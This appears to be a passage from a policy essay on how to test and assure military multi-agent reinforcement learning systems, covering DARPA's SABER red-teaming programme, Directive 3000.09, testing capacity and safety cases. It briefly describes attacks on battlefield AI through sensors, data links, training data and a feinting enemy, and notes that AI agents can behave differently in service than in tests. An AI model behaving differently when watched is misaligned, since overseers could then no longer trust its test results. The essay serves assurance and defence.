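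A similar filter could keep a MARL-controlled drone inside an agreed area or stop it firing near friendly troops, provided its sensors report their positions correctly. It couldn't stop the drone from falling for a feint, because nobody can write a formula for how close a battle is to becoming a trap.

*Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), written by a military test pilot, lists what the X-62A leaves out: real-world sensors, contested environments, uncooperative adversaries, and missions other than air-to-air. Two successor programmes should fill some of these gaps. AIR will use several agents with incomplete information, and VENOM will use F-16s with their normal operational equipment.

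ACE is good evidence that a learned policy can move from a simulator to a real aircraft under careful supervision, but it provides almost no evidence about inferring doctrine, because the fights involved one or two aircraft and the opponent's aim was obvious. A Red brigade has hundreds of vehicles and may be trying to hide its aim.

### Attacking the system in the field

Field trials can include a team that attacks the AI. DARPA is building one through SABER, short for Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) explains that researchers have mostly demonstrated such attacks in laboratories, where they control the data and can see inside the AI. Dabholkar and colleagues assumed much the same access when they altered a learned commander's map. DARPA says the security risks on a battlefield "remain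 largely unknown".

The SABER team will attack autonomous vehicles in a series of exercises. SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* describes four months of planning, nine months of work on uncrewed ground vehicles, a similar stage with drones, and a final stage for writing up the lessons. The attackers may manipulate the surroundings, the sensors, the data links or the training data.

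According to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), each exercise will last at least a week, and the attackers will start with different amounts of information about their target, from full access to almost none. This could show how much harm an enemy can do without first stealing the software, which the laboratory work left open. The exercises will also measure how attacks affect a human supervisor's decisions, so an attack that confuses the AI but not the person watching it should count for less.

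SABER would still leave much of a MARL system untested. DARPA told bidders to assume that the vehicles operate independently rather than swarm. It focused on "discriminative" AI, which mainly classifies sensor data, and it is not paying for new defences. An attack that makes a drone mistake a truck for a tank is relevant to any system that relies on the drone's reports, but it doesn't test whether Red could teach Blue's planners a false doctrine.

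These descriptions contain no findings. Proposals were due in May 2025 and the programme lasts 24 months, so it can't finish before May 2027. Participants in the exercises need security clearances, and DARPA must approve any publication, so the public may never see the detailed results.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main US policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, calls for realistic testing to give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work as expected against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures" (Department of Defense, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, January 2023). This is the right kind of test for software that exploits an opponent, because testing against a scripted opponent would not be enough. But the policy doesn't put a number on "sufficient", so much depends on who decides whether a weapon has met the standard.

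Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. They need a new review if their algorithms, or the countermeasures expected from an enemy, change so much that the earlier approval no longer applies. A system that retrained whenever Red changed its doctrine might need a new review every few weeks. Officials could avoid repeated reviews by approving the system at the start for use against a wide range of doctrines, but then the original tests would have to cover that range.

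The directive doesn't apply to systems that aren't weapons, such as an artificial enemy in a classroom or planning software that only makes recommendations, even if soldiers act on them. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues that the whole chain of software from detection to strike should count as a weapon system. That would bring more targeting software under the directive, though perhaps not software that proposes where to send a tank company. The directive doesn't cover early research either, as Michael Horowitz, then a Pentagon policy official, told reporters in remarks quoted by Breaking Defense.

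The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and then review it every year. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* still described the update as pending in late July, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued it since. The 2023 text is the latest version whose contents are public. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that a Senate panel has also approved rules, an early step towards a law.

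DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) describes the Pentagon as largely unforthcoming about how strictly officials apply the present rules. Without examples of what reviewers have accepted or rejected, outsiders can't tell what "sufficient confidence" has meant in practice.

### Who would do the testing?

According to *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities* (2026), the Pentagon's core rules for buying software require each programme to write a test strategy, but give less guidance on how to judge a system whose results vary from run to run, or how to test it when conditions change. Those are the central problems in testing a learned policy. The Pentagon's AI office covers them in supplementary guidance, so a programme manager who reads only the core rules could write a plan that looks acceptable but doesn't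 address them.

Under the 2023 directive, the Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, sets standards for realistic tests, approves test plans for major programmes, and judges whether weapons under its oversight have met those standards. It also sets standards for collecting data after fielding. This work takes specialists, but in May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 46 people, about half its earlier size. Toh and Ayoub (2026), in *The Business of Military AI*, say that the Pentagon has sharply curtailed its testing of major weapons while adopting AI faster. They add that the Pentagon may be unable to get the data it needs to check performance because companies own the software.

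The White House memorandum calls for standard methods of testing national-security AI within 120 days and, if Congress provides the money, a dedicated test range. It defines robustness to include performance outside the intended operating conditions, a stricter standard than the one used in many of the experiments on learned tactics. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* points out that such a standard is only as good as the means to verify it. A test range would be little improvement without enough independent testers.

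Australia has a similar gap between principles and practice. Its March 2026 policy provides for accountable officers and control measures, according to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026). An article in The Cove, the Australian Army's professional-development site, objects that the policy sets no operational standard yet. The article describes a commander who must take responsibility for a machine's target recommendation within ninety seconds, without having built, reviewed or fully audited the software. Naming an accountable officer establishes whom to blame, but doesn't give that officer a way to recognise a bad recommendation.

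### Speed or proof first?

Supporters of rapid fielding argue that if a planning tool would save soldiers' lives, every month of testing means more deaths, and that the human staff it would assist also make mistakes. Toh and Ayoub report that Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, blames regulation and bureaucracy for the West's loss of deterrence against China. Palantir sells military AI, so Sankar has a financial interest in faster purchases, but this doesn't make the argument wrong.

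Skipping tests can win more battles, even if some new counters are flawed. In the earlier example, where Red changes its doctrine every 30 days, Blue wins 57% of its battles if it spends five days testing each new counter, and 67% if it skips the tests and every counter works. But some new counters might have a hidden flaw and win only 10% of battles. If testing caught every flaw, and Blue then kept its outdated counter, which wins 30%, testing would raise Blue's overall win rate only if more than about 45% of new counters were flawed.

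That calculation assumes that a flawed counter would only lose battles. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026), in a letter to Hegseth about the plan to revise Directive 3000.09, worries about friendly fire and civilian deaths. An enemy might even provoke such incidents so that host countries stop letting US forces use their bases or airspace. One such incident could outweigh many won battles. Errors might also occur in every brigade at once if they all used the same policy.

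*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that military AI should be shown to meet the risk thresholds for other safety-critical systems before it is used. It also argues that AI developers have replaced established safety methods with vaguer ones. The paper is mainly about foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots, but a MARL policy that controls weapons could do at least as much harm.

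The war in Ukraine offers some evidence both for testing longer and for fielding early. Toh and Ayoub report that autonomous drones from US start-ups proved error-prone, hard to repair and easy to jam. More testing might have revealed these problems before anyone depended on the drones. But using them in a real war exposed the problems quickly, and Ukraine limited the damage by not relying on them much. Early fielding is easiest to defend when people can stop using the system without losing a battle.

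### Safety cases

Test results need an explanation of why they should apply in combat. Engineers in nuclear power and aviation provide one in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. This lets a reviewer challenge weak steps in the reasoning rather than having only a large set of results to judge.

Frontier AI developers have taken up the idea since 2024. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises their approach and notes that they have used such cases to justify a finished system at deployment. An argument written that late can reveal a design flaw, but the developers will have less time and money to fix it.

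Richard and colleagues apply assurance cases to military command, where the Pentagon launched Agent Network in June 2026 and promised rigorous testing. An assurance case consists of a claim, evidence, and an argument connecting them. After reviewing 240 testing practices, they conclude that the argument is the weak part for AI agents, because the agents can behave differently in service than in tests. Existing methods can't support a broad claim that such a system is reliable, but once they mature, they might support narrower claims that cover a limited mission and have an expiry date.

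The study covers agents built on large general-purpose models and excludes classical machine learning, so its findings may not all apply to MARL. A frozen policy is easier to test in one respect, because its weights stay the same between missions. But a policy that Blue keeps retraining has the same problem of outdated evidence.

For the river crossing, a useful claim might be that Blue's planning software finds any ambush that a Red platoon could mount with known weapons within five kilometres of the ford. The evidence could include tests against hidden opponents and trained attackers, and a month of attempts by human experts to plan an ambush that the software misses. Blue would have to explain why these tests represent what Red could do. The claim would expire if Red acquired drones or Blue updated the software. It is much narrower than "the software understands Red's doctrine", but an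 independent reviewer could check it.

### How much evidence for each use?

The four uses need different amounts of evidence because people have different amounts of time to catch a mistake in each. In the table below, each use also needs the evidence listed for the uses above it.

| Use | A costly mistake | Evidence needed before use |
|---|---|---|
| Practice opponent | Officers learn a habit that fails against the real Red | Games against unfamiliar players, with instructors reviewing the tactics |
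| Comparing plans | The staff picks a plan with a hidden weakness | A trained attacker, human experts, a second simulator, and results for several possible Red doctrines |
| Advice during battle | A commander acts on a false prediction | Field exercises with real sensors, planted false patterns and realistic time pressure |
| Commanding armed units | The agents attack friendly troops or civilians | Trials with safety crews, independently enforced limits on area and targets, senior review, and retesting after every update |

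The test team should also give the wrong doctrine to any system that relies on a model of Red's doctrine and measure how badly it performs, because no peacetime test can establish that Blue has understood a real enemy correctly. Suppose the wrong doctrine cuts the system's win rate from 90% to 30%. Blue must then identify the doctrine correctly at least 75% of the time to match a general-purpose policy that wins 75% of the time whatever Red's doctrine is. If Blue's only evidence is a handful of skirmishes that Red may have staged, Blue should use the general-purpose policy.
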